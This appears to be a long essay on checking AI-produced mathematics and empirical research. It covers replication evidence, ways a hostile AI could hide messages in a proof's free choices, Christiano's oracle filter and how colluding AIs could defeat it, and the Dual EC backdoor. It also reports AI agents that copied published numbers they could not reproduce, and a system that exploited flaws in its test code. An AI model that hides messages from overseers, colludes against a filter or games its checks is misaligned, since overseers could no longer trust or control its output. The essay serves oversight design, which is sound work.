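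The way AI systems write proofs may add to the work of checking them. In the experiment on Euclid, about 40% of the citations in AI proofs were to basic definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The AI proofs were also longer on average. Readers have fewer familiar theorems to recognise when a proof often cites first principles, although nobody has measured whether the Riemann proof is written this way.

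McBurnett noted that, at the end of November, nobody had yet read the whole original proof. No person had re-derived the result either, so nobody could have used it yet under a strict rule that people must re-derive a result before using it.

| Case | Who or what checked it | Finding | Did people re-derive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | Thomas Bloom | The solutions were already in the literature | Not needed |
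| First Proof, February 2026 | Outside experts | At least five of OpenAI's ten proofs likely correct, one confident answer wrong | The setters had solved the problems beforehand |
| Unit distances, May 2026 | Nine outside mathematicians | Correct | Yes, with guidance |
| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | Isabelle, and anyone who repeats the calculation | Correct | Tao explained the example |
| Matroid polynomials, July 2026 | Cheng and Liu | Correct, and it also refuted a second conjecture | Yes, with guidance |
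| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Lean, and reviewers who wrote 18 reports | No confirmed error in a main result, Chapter 8 not fully verified | Only in part |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Lean for under half of the main results | Three withdrawn over one sign error, fourteen revised | No sign of it for most |
| Eleven preprints from that release | OSVerify, then human experts | A mistake in each, main conclusions survived | None reported |
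| Quantum Yang–Mills theory, October 2026 | A computer, then five outside experts | Accepted, with a complaint about credit | None reported |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Lean and further computer checks | Correct | Not by the end of November |

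## What redoing empirical studies has shown

Reasoning is enough to settle the chord formula, but not to find out how human bodies react to a drug, so anyone re-deriving an AI's empirical finding has to redo at least part of the study.

### Three ways to redo a study

Suppose an AI analyses a drug trial and reports that the drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points more than a placebo. In a computational reproduction, a second person applies the same analysis to the same data. If she gets 2 points, the AI may have miscopied a figure or described a different analysis from the one it ran. If she gets 6, she knows only that the report matches the calculation. The calculation could still be wrong, because if the script counts some patients twice, rerunning it will repeat the error.

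In a reanalysis, she keeps the data but makes different reasonable choices about how to analyze it. For example, the AI may have left out patients who stopped taking their pills. If she includes them and the difference shrinks to 1 point, the finding depended on that choice. A result that stays about the same after such changes is called robust. She may also discover the double counting, because she has to work out what the script does before she can change it. She will not discover that one clinic's blood pressure monitor was faulty, because she is using the same data.

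A replication, usually with new patients, can expose a chance result, faulty or invented data, or an effect that occurs in only one hospital. But it can also repeat a flaw in the original design. For example, if a drug tastes bitter and the placebo does not, patients in both the original trial and the replication can guess which one they are taking.

### Running the analysis again

Much of the recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

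For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They could get the original authors' data for only 24% of them. They assessed 143 papers, including some whose datasets they had to rebuild from the original sources. They reproduced the reported numbers exactly for about 54% of the assessed papers, and at least approximately for 74%.

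Success depended heavily on how much the analysts had to rebuild. Results matched exactly for 75% of papers when the analysts had the original data and code, 43% when they had only the data and wrote new code from the paper's description, and 11% when they also had to assemble the dataset. The papers in these groups differ in other ways too, so missing code may not explain the whole gap. Miske and colleagues also stress that a mismatch does not prove the finding wrong, since the description may be incomplete or the analyst may have made a mistake. Anyone who rebuilds an AI's analysis from its written account will probably find many mismatches and have to trace the cause of each.

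The Institute for Replication is a network of researchers who redo published studies. Its *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. About 85% were computationally reproducible, but the teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, including large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabeled main treatment variable. Rerunning the code can reproduce the published results exactly without revealing such errors, so a team has to read the code to find them.

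In 23 cases, a team rewrote the analysis in different statistical software, which is close to re-deriving it. The results had major differences from the original in three of these cases and minor differences in ten.

The teams also tried other reasonable choices, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. More experienced teams found the results less robust, probably because they knew better where to look. The work took an average of 13 days per study. *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents on similar work, reports that 347 social scientists took part.

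In SCORE's own reanalyses, as in the study of red cards in football, competent people often got different numbers from the same data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data behind each claim. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but their estimate of the effect size was close to the original only 34% of the time.

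### The Duke cancer predictors

The best-known reconstruction of a single study concerns cancer treatment. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported in *Nature Medicine* that they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They started with laboratory-grown cancer cells whose responses to many drugs were known. For each drug, they compared the most sensitive cells with the most resistant and picked out genes whose activity differed between the two groups. They then used the activity of those genes in a patient's tumour to predict whether the drug would help.

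Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two of its biostatisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to examine it. Much of the data was public, but the published description of the processing was not detailed enough to follow. Baggerly and Coombes had to infer which cells the Duke team had used and how it had chosen the genes, trying one possibility after another until their results resembled the published lists and figures. They called this work forensic bioinformatics. Baggerly later estimated that it took about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work for one person.

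Most of the errors they found were simple:

- The published gene lists were off by one row. If a column of names slips down one row in a spreadsheet, every measurement gets its neighbour's name, so the lists named the wrong genes.
- A few genes still did not fit after Baggerly and Coombes had corrected the slip. Some of them were not on the chip that the team had used to measure gene activity.
- For some drugs, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were the wrong way round. A doctor who followed such a predictor would choose the drug for the patients it was least likely to help.
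- In the data for testing one predictor, some samples appeared more than once, and some of the copies had contradictory labels.

The journal's referees had passed the paper, and a referee who read only the article could hardly have seen the errors. A computational reproduction could also have missed them, because if the Duke team had supplied a script containing the slipped column, running it would have produced the published gene lists. Baggerly and Coombes found the errors by comparing each result with what the measurements should have looked like.

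They published a critique in *Nature Medicine* in 2007. The Duke team replied that the method worked, and Duke began three clinical trials in which the predictors helped determine each patient's chemotherapy. In 2009, Baggerly and Coombes published a longer critique in a statistics journal, warning that the errors might be putting patients at risk. Duke suspended the trials and asked outside experts to review the method. The experts, who worked from data supplied by the Duke team, endorsed the method, so the trials resumed in early 2010.

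In July 2010 the newsletter *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Duke suspended the trials again and closed them permanently later that year, after they had enrolled more than 100 patients. *Nature Medicine* retracted the paper in 2011, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had included false data in published research and a grant application.

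Experts found the errors after 1,500 hours of work, but Duke ended the trials only after a reporter had checked Potti's CV. The outside reviewers were independent of the Duke team but relied on its data. Someone who reanalyses an AI's dataset likewise relies on data from the source they are checking.

### Repeating studies with new data

Baggerly and Coombes worked with existing data. The best-known large project to collect new data is reported in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), for which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the original studies. The project took more than five years.

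Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015, with samples about five times as large on average. In their 2018 report, 13 of the 21 (62%) showed a significant effect in the same direction as the original. The effects were about half the original size.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail for the team to write a protocol from the text alone, and many of the original authors gave little or no help. The team finished 50 experiments from 23 papers and published its overall results in 2021. When the original experiment had reported a positive effect, the replication's effect was typically 85% smaller. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on 47 biomedical experiments.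 Between 15% and 45% of them replicated, depending on the criterion.

SCORE's replication study is larger and covers more fields. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

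The success rate depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself.

Reanalysis changed effect sizes much less. In the Institute for Replication's project, the median effect after reanalysis was 99% of the published one. The two projects cover different fields and years, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that many published effects are too large because of the particular data the researchers happened to collect, so reanalysing the same data will give a similar answer.

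### Why a failed replication may not mean an error

Chance alone can make many replications fail. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Each study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a significant result when there is none. On average they will get

10 × 0.5 = 5 true findings and 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false ones.

If journals publish all of these findings and nothing else, and a replication detects a real effect 90% of the time, about 4.5 of the true findings and almost none of the false ones will replicate. That is only about half of the published findings. The numbers are invented, but they give a replication rate close to SCORE's without any mistake in the design, data or code. A person who re-derived every step of the original analyses would therefore have found no errors.

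A replication can also fail when the original finding was true. In the example, that happens 10% of the time. The second team may make its own mistakes, or the studies may differ in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues ask how someone today should repeat a 2009 study of American politics that showed people a picture of President Obama. The new team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the new participants' country. Each choice rests on an assumption about why the original effect occurred, which may be wrong.

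A successful replication is not conclusive either, because both studies may have the same design flaw, like the bitter drug.

### People, ChatGPT and coding agents

The Institute for Replication also tested whether AI helps people redo studies. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the rest, ChatGPT led the work, and the people were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

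| | People alone | People with ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as teams without it but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the claims under test, such as a wrongly defined outcome. The experiment does not establish why, but members of the assisted teams said in later interviews that they had given ChatGPT small jobs such as finding files and writing routine code. They may therefore have read less of the original code themselves.

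The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is weak evidence about current systems. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Almost all the tasks involved results that people had already reproduced, so the conditions were favourable.

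Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the replication files. When Claude Code could also read the paper, it gave the right answer in only 19 of its 30 attempts (63%). In the others it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that it could not reproduce the result. Alizadeh and colleagues also instructed the agents to look for analyses that agreed with the paper. Codex then scored 60% on the impossible tasks, compared with 90% when it had the paper but no such instruction. Claude Code's score had already fallen when it was given the paper without the instruction.

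A laboratory that wants an AI to check a result should withhold the reported answer, as it would from a person doing a blind re-derivation. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) had agents write new analysis code from the descriptions in 48 social science papers that people had verified as reproducible. For the three best agents, the new estimate had the same sign as the original more than 85% of the time and fell within its 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. The most common source of mismatches was a difference between the original paper and its own code. A paper's code can reproduce its numbers even if the text describes the code incorrectly.

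Much of the remaining difficulty in redoing studies comes from details that researchers don't write down. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares 40 agent runs with 20 human teams and traces most of the persistent misses it examined to undocumented details or inconsistencies in the original study. An AI could record its choices far more fully than most people do, which would make its work easier to redo.

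### Redoing experiments that an AI produced

Independent checks of AI-produced experiments are still scarce, and none seems to match the scale of SCORE. Two early examples concern systems from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025, Sakana announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could write programs for graphics chips that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outsiders reran the code within days, and one found that a program with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was three times slower. The system had exploited a flaw in the test code to avoid some of the checks for correct output. Sakana acknowledged the problem.

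Joeran Beel and colleagues evaluated another of the company's systems, the AI Scientist, which plans machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes them up. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and some of the others gave misleading results. One was supposed to save energy but used more computing power, and the system reported its better accuracy as an improvement. Rerunning that experiment would have given the same accuracy, so catching the problem required checking the results against the experiment's goal.

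Both systems are far behind current ones, so these cases show what kinds of errors to look for but not how common they are now. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a researcher who tried to rebuild 255 human-written machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. A similar failure rate for AI-written papers would therefore not show that they were worse.

### What understanding added to running the study again

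No experiment has separated the two benefits by having some people study the original work closely without rerunning it and others rerun it without studying it. The comparison of human and AI teams comes closest. Teams with and without ChatGPT reproduced the published numbers equally often, but the teams without it found more than twice as many major errors, a difference that rerunning the code cannot explain. People also found the coding errors in a quarter of the Institute for Replication's studies and the reversed labels at Duke by working out what the code or data should have contained.

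Rerunning the same analysis mainly exposed missing files, broken code and numbers that did not match the text. These findings are useful, and current agents can do much of this work. Only new data exposed chance findings, and about half of the papers in the fields that SCORE covers did not replicate. A person who understood those studies perfectly could have judged some of them weak, for instance because of small samples, but could not have known which would fail.

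Close study of the data and code is therefore the better way to find mistakes in an AI's empirical work, while replication is better for finding out whether the effect is real. A rule that required only understanding would accept many of the findings that failed in SCORE. Replication also takes some understanding, because the second team has to decide which features of the original study matter. The cancer biology team could not write any of its protocols from the published papers alone.

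## How re-derivation could remove hidden content, and what still gets through

Like peer review, double-checking and replication, the rule is meant to catch errors. It is also meant to remove anything the AI has hidden in its work. How well it does that depends less on a person's skill at spotting mistakes than on how much of the AI's output she keeps.

### Counting the free choices in a proof

Suppose an AI proves a theorem in 200 steps and can write each step in two equally good ways. It might write x < y or y > x, for example, or deal with even numbers before odd ones. The proof then has 2²⁰⁰ correct versions. If one version of each step stands for 0 and the other for 1, the proof can carry a hidden message of 200 bits, or 25 letters of ordinary computer text, to someone who knows the code.

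The pattern need not look suspicious. If human writers choose the first version 90% of the time, an AI that used both equally often might attract attention. But an AI that matched the human frequencies could still hide about 0.47 bits per step, or 94 bits in the whole proof.

The AI could also hide bits without a list of interchangeable phrases. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), a paper on hiding the existence of messages, describes a writer who runs each finished sentence through a function with a secret key. The function returns 0 or 1. If that isn't the bit the writer wants to send, which happens about half the time, the writer rephrases the sentence. An AI could hide ten bits in each sentence by trying about 1,024 phrasings on average. Two hundred sentences would then hold 2,000 bits, so 200 bits is a modest estimate.

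A person who writes her own proof makes all these choices herself, and they don't have to be random. If she always writes x < y, her habit removes the message as well as a coin toss would, because her choice doesn't depend on the AI's.

A canonical form removes the choices. In the chord problem, the AI could hide 40 bits in the order of fifteen chords. A rule that lists chords by the numbers of their endpoints (1–2, 1–3 and so on) permits only one order, so the order carries no bits. If a person fixes the statement of a theorem and a public rule fixes every symbol of its proof, even a proof written by an AI carries no bits.

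Few proofs have such a rule. A program can sort lists and rename variables, but it leaves unchanged every choice its programmer did not think of. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, any hidden message that remains can be no longer than the difference between the space needed to store a text exactly and the space needed to store only its meaning. Nobody knows how to measure the space needed to store only the meaning of a mathematical argument.

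### The warden who rewrites letters

The theory of such messages grew out of arms control. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, the Carter administration proposed moving 100 American missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union could count them without knowing where they were. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send a single bit to report whether the silo held a missile, with a digital signature to prove that the report was genuine. If the sensor could hide ten more bits in the signature, it could identify its silo, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 places.

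Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories noticed the flaw. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons wrote the story down about 20 years later and may have confused some details, including which missile it concerned. The United States never used the system, apparently because it cost too much.

In 1983 Simmons published a puzzle about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. A warden will carry their letters only if he can read them and they look innocent. The prisoners therefore need a way to hide a second message inside the permitted one, which Simmons called a subliminal channel. Anderson and Petitcolas describe the puzzle as a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was still classified.

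Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the simplest case. The sender has two secret keys, and a letter encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text. The warden decrypts the letter and finds the text he expected. The receiver also works out which key the sender used, which gives him one extra bit. Simmons argued that detecting such a channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher, in which case reading the letters more carefully would not help.

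Some signature schemes leave much more room for a hidden message because each signature depends on a random number. The signer can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the message. The remedy in *Nuclear Command and Control* is a deterministic scheme, a canonical form for signatures in which the signer has no random number to choose.

Another remedy is for the warden to alter the letters, which cryptographers call being an active warden, as opposed to a passive one who only reads them. Anderson and Petitcolas recount that a wartime censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

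How much hidden content a warden removes depends on how deeply he rewrites the text. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher reportedly had word processors encode ministers' identities in the spacing between words, to trace leaks to the press. Retyping a document would have removed that code. Rephrasing it would also remove a message hidden in the choice of synonyms. But a short story could carry a message in the towns it mentions and their order, and removing that might require a new plot.

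Re-derivation is the strongest form of rewriting because it replaces the method as well as the wording. In the chord problem, the AI could add the chords one at a time, or it could use Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of points, lines and regions in a drawing. This choice can carry one bit, which would survive any rephrasing. A mathematician who re-derives the result without seeing the AI's proof chooses her own method, so the AI's choice doesn't pass that bit into her proof.

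Someone who re-derives a result without seeing the AI's argument also has an advantage over a warden who edits it. Anderson and Petitcolas conclude that an active warden can block a message completely if he understands the possible variations as well as the sender does and can separate them from the content. An AI may know many variations that a human editor would never notice, but the person re-deriving the result doesn't have to notice them because she isn't editing the AI's argument.

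### Christiano's yes-or-no questions

Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) proposes a way to obtain a canonical proof from a hostile AI. All of the AI's output goes through a filter that contains an automatic proof checker. Releasing whatever valid proof the AI supplies would be too risky, since a correct proof could also contain an encoded threat. The filter therefore reports only whether it has received a valid proof that meets the conditions set by the AI's owner. That report is one bit, so a person can think through what might follow from each of the two answers.

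The owner first asks for a proof one binary digit long, then two, and so on until the filter reports a success. She then fixes the digits from left to right. Suppose the only valid proofs are 0110, 1010 and 1011. The questions would go like this:

| Question | Answer | What the owner knows |
|---|---|---|
| Can you find a proof of length 1, 2 or 3? (three questions) | No, no, no | The proof is longer |
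| Of length 4? | Yes | The proof has four digits |
| Starting with 0? | Yes | 0 _ _ _ |
| Starting with 00? | No | 01 _ _ |
| Starting with 010? | No | 011 _ |
| Is it 0110? | Yes | 0110 |

The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs. The AI has supplied all the mathematical ability but has not chosen among the proofs. A commenter defending the scheme described it as "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness".

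A proof of n digits takes about 2n questions this way, which is too many for a long proof. Christiano sketches a faster version that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. About 40 questions find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range, and the rest find how many random conditions to impose. Each condition rules out about half of the valid proofs, so ten conditions would reduce 1,000 proofs to about one. The filter can then let the whole proof out, because the AI has no other valid proof to choose. The result is a random valid proof rather than the alphabetically first one.

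The scheme assumes that the AI can affect the world only through the filter. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, an earlier post, discusses how to build such a box. The timing of an answer could also carry a message, so the filter accepts proofs for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports at the end. The checker must also have no faults that an AI could exploit. One commenter objected that complex software almost always has bugs, and others replied that a proof checker can be very simple. The bugs that AI systems found in Lean's kernel in 2026 support the objection, at least for a checker as complicated as Lean's.

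Christiano's most doubtful assumption is that each AI would value its own release above everything else. Each question goes to a new AI. If it supplies a proof, the owner releases it to a place where it can do no harm, and otherwise she destroys it. Because the checker has to see a proof, the only answer an AI can fake is a no, by withholding a proof it could have supplied, and it will be destroyed for doing so.

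Suppose that 1011 contains a harmful message. If the AI asked for a proof starting with 0 withholds 0110, and a later AI withholds 1010, the owner ends up with 1011. The two AIs have sacrificed themselves to choose the answer, even though the procedure was meant to leave them no choice.

Critics argued that AIs might do this without communicating, because each could work out how the others would reason. One critic raised with Christiano the示例 problem in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, which considers two machines with different goals. Before they know which of them will control the universe, both might want to agree that the winner will hand control to the loser if the loser could make much more use of it. The puzzle is whether the winner should keep the agreement afterwards. If so, an AI in Christiano's scheme might also keep to a joint plan that turns out to require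 its destruction.

*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* extends the worry to any set of AIs that can each say very little. Together they could spell out the design of a more powerful AI, which would later reward them all. According to the post, this would depend on how the AIs make decisions, what incentives they have and what precautions people take. Christiano first replied that an AI has nothing to gain from a plan that destroys it, and later added to the original post, "This scheme doesn't work at all."

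A simpler weakness is that the owner gets only the shortest proof the AIs were able, or willing, to find. It is hard to confirm that a long proof is the shortest, unlike checking that a list is in alphabetical order, so the canonical form depends on the AIs' honesty. When a person writes the proof herself, the AI no longer chooses any of it.

### What the filter does not stop

Even a perfect blind re-derivation starts from something the AI supplied. If an AI has proved 1,024 theorems and reports one, its choice can carry up to ten bits of hidden information, which survive however the person proves the theorem. If it reports ten theorems in an order it chooses, the selection and order together can carry about 100 bits. Sorting the theorems by a fixed rule lowers that to about 78.

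Even if a laboratory chose the problems itself, the AI could send a message by pretending to fail at some of them, as in Christiano's scheme. If it can solve all of 100 problems, it can send up to 100 bits through its choice of which to answer. OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted. An AI that could solve all 4,000 and chose which 372 to answer could send almost 1,800 bits. A real model could presumably send fewer, because many of the problems are too hard for it.

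Whether a few bits matter depends on what the receiver already knows. Ten bits were enough to identify a missile silo, but they cannot describe a computer program. One design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) relies on this by limiting how much information an AI that only answers questions can transmit. With enough effort, people could consider in advance what each of the 1,024 answers possible with ten bits might lead to, but they could not do that for 2²⁰⁰ answers.

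The wording of a claim can carry more bits than the choice of subject. Suppose an AI states a theorem with the constant 4.7312, although any constant between 4 and 5 would make an equally useful theorem. The four digits after the decimal point can carry 13 bits of hidden content. A mathematician who proves the statement exactly as she received it will copy all four digits into her own paper, even if she never saw the AI's proof. She can avoid this by working out her own constant or rounding the AI's to one that still makes the theorem true.

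Re-derivation also doesn't remove harmful content hidden in the result itself, because the person rebuilds it along with the result. If an AI designs a molecule that is poisonous in a way nobody has tested for, a chemist who synthesises it from scratch will make the same poison. A programmer who writes new code to an AI's specification will reproduce any weakness in the specification. The same would happen to someone implementing Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator whose prescribed constants could conceal a backdoor.

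Christiano's scheme has the same limitation. It is meant to stop an AI from picking a harmful solution, but the solution may be harmful anyway. Christiano mentions the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity. People have to test the result and examine its effects to protect against that.

The filter also comes too late to protect a person who has read the AI's pages, since they can influence her even if she leaves every word of them out of her own work. A comment on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* makes the similar point that an AI's output can affect people while they inspect it to see whether it meets a specification.

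That post suggests limiting what an AI can express. For instance, an AI that looks for bugs might be allowed to mark lines of code but not to explain in words why it marked them. The post admits that marking lines still directs people's attention, much as a magician does.

Predictions are a special case because people can make them come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an AI with a lot of freedom in phrasing an answer may choose a self-fulfilling prophecy. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An analyst who later re-derives the prediction from the bank's accounts cannot undo the withdrawals. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the AI chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it, so it has no reason to pick an answer for its effect on readers.

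Working blind protects the mathematician from most of this, but someone still has to give her the claim. A colleague who extracts it from the AI's manuscript may also pass on a misleading hint they read there. It would be safer to have the AI submit the claim separately, in a fixed format that leaves little room for comment.

### What guided re-derivation copies

A mathematician who works with guidance will reuse some of the AI's argument. Suppose she copies the AI's choice at half of the 200 steps and tosses a coin at the other half. Half of the coin tosses will match the AI's choices by chance, so she agrees with it at 75% of the steps. About a quarter of the bits the receiver sees are therefore wrong, and the receiver doesn't know which ones. The AI can compensate by repeating parts of the message. Under information theory, the message can carry at most about 0.19 bits per step, or 38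 bits in all.

If the AI can predict which steps she will copy, it can put the message in those steps and use all 100 of them. This may not be difficult to predict, because she will probably choose her own variable names and phrasing but is likely to copy a strange construction that she could not have invented. Suppose the proof multiplies both sides of an inequality by 3.1847, when any number between 3 and 4 would work. She can use 3.5 instead if she understands why the number is there, but otherwise she will keep every digit.

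Understanding the proof therefore helps her remove hidden content in a way that careful copying cannot, because she has to recognise a free choice before she can make it differently. It is harder for her to replace an unusual lemma or method that the whole proof depends on, and those are also the parts she needed guidance for.

### Keeping the theorem and deleting the proof

The table compares the options for an AI that picks one of 1,024 theorems and proves it in 200 steps, each of which has two versions. It assumes that a person has put the theorem's statement into a canonical form.

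| What people do | Is the claim verified? | Room for a message in the choice of theorem | Room for a message in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a formal proof unread and keep the file | Yes, if the formal statement matches the claim | 10 bits | 200 bits |
| Re-derive with guidance, copying half of the steps | Yes, unless the person repeats the AI's mistake | 10 bits | About 38 bits, or 100 if the AI can predict what she copies |
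| Re-derive blind | Yes, unless the person makes the same mistake independently | 10 bits | None |
| Check a formal proof, then delete it | Yes, if the formal statement matches the claim | 10 bits | None |

A proof assistant accepts every valid version of a step, so it verifies the claim but leaves all the free choices in the file, where they could encode hidden content. If each of the 17 million lines in the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved one free choice between two versions, the file could hold about 2 megabytes of hidden content, as much as several novels. This capacity is not evidence that the file contains a message.

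Deleting the proof after the check would remove all of that, leaving only the theorem and the fact that its proof passed, much as in Christiano's filter. For someone who only wants to cite the theorem, this keeps out as much hidden content as a blind re-derivation and saves an expert weeks of work. The laboratory would have to run the check on an isolated computer, ideally with several independently written kernels, because a hostile AI might design the proof file to exploit a bug. It also could not check the proof again later unless it stored the file where nobody, including other AI systems, could read it.

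Another low-effort option is to have a second AI act as the warden by rewriting the proof. This would remove the message only if the second AI changed the choices that encode it and did not cooperate with the first AI. The second AI could also add a message of its own.

Deletion does not work when people need the argument itself. A mathematician who wants to use the method on another problem needs a source to learn it from, and a company cannot delete a program it intends to run. For code, the closest equivalent is to have a programmer write a new version from a human-written specification, and to run that version instead.

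## Cases of hidden content, and what exposed it

Writing a new program from a specification keeps out hidden content only if the specification itself contains none. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published the specification of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. The full text was public, yet it almost certainly contained a backdoor.

### Two unexplained constants

Computers use random numbers as secret keys. They also send some random numbers openly, for instance when they set up a secure connection to a website. An attacker who can calculate the secret numbers from the public ones can read the encrypted messages.

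The method, Dual EC for short, keeps a secret number called its state. It combines the state with a constant Q to produce an output, and with a constant P to produce the next state. Both constants are points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. NIST's standard listed P and Q without explaining how Q was chosen.

A toy version with ordinary numbers shows the danger. Let Q be 5 and P be 10, and replace every result by its remainder after division by 23. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. Someone who sees only the 17 should not be able to work out the 14. But 5³ leaves 10, so P is the cube of Q, and the next state is the cube of the output. An attacker who knows this can cube 17 to get the next state, 14, and then calculate the next output, 13, and every output after it.

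In the toy version, anyone can find the exponent 3 by trying a few numbers. On the real curve, nobody knows a feasible way to find the corresponding number from P and Q alone. But whoever created the constants could have picked that number first, calculated one point from the other, and kept the number as a key.

Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson explained this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not know the secret number for the published points, so they tested the attack with their own Q. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so they had to try 65,536 possibilities. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

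NIST's John Kelsey, one of the standard's authors, had been told the crucial fact three years earlier. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email from October 2004 in which he asked a colleague where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. That private key is the number an attacker needs. The colleague added that the National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected the idea of generating Q by a standard rule and had forbidden public discussion of it. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

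Researchers could tell from the standard that a backdoor was possible, but not whether anyone held the key. The best evidence came from leaks in 2013, when newspapers reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. By then, dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC, and one used it by default. Bernstein and colleagues describe tests in which researchers put their own points into several libraries and attacked secure connections. Most of the attacks took between a few seconds and about three hours.

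Rewriting the program from the standard would have kept the backdoor. Generating a new random point Q would have removed it, because the designer's secret number would not work with the new point. Shumow and Ferguson recommended doing this for every copy of the generator. NIST published instructions for generating new points but advised users not to do so, and only products that used the official points could get government certification.

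Shumow and Ferguson also suggested dropping more bits from each output. Dropping half of a 256-bit output would give an attacker 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try instead of 2¹⁶. Two researchers in Eindhoven had objected in 2006 that the outputs were not random enough. The obvious fix for that problem was also to output far fewer bits, which would have closed the backdoor before anyone had publicly mentioned one.

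### Constants that anyone can recompute

Designers can avoid this kind of suspicion by calculating their constants from something they could not have influenced, such as the digits of π, and publishing the method. Cryptographers call the results nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. The Brainpool elliptic curves, published in 2005, use π and e in this way.

With such numbers, users of a standard don't have to trust the designer's constant, because they can re-derive it from the recipe and compare. Once everyone has agreed on the recipe, it works like a canonical form.

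But the designer usually picks the recipe. The designer could start from π, e or the square root of 2, begin at the first digit or the hundredth, and scramble the digits in any of several standard ways. Suppose 1,000 recipes look equally natural, and the designer secretly knows how to break one curve in every 1,000. The chance that at least one recipe produces a breakable curve is then about 63%. If the designer publishes that recipe, anyone who re-derives the constant will get the correct value and still have a weak curve.

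### Seeds that came from a clock

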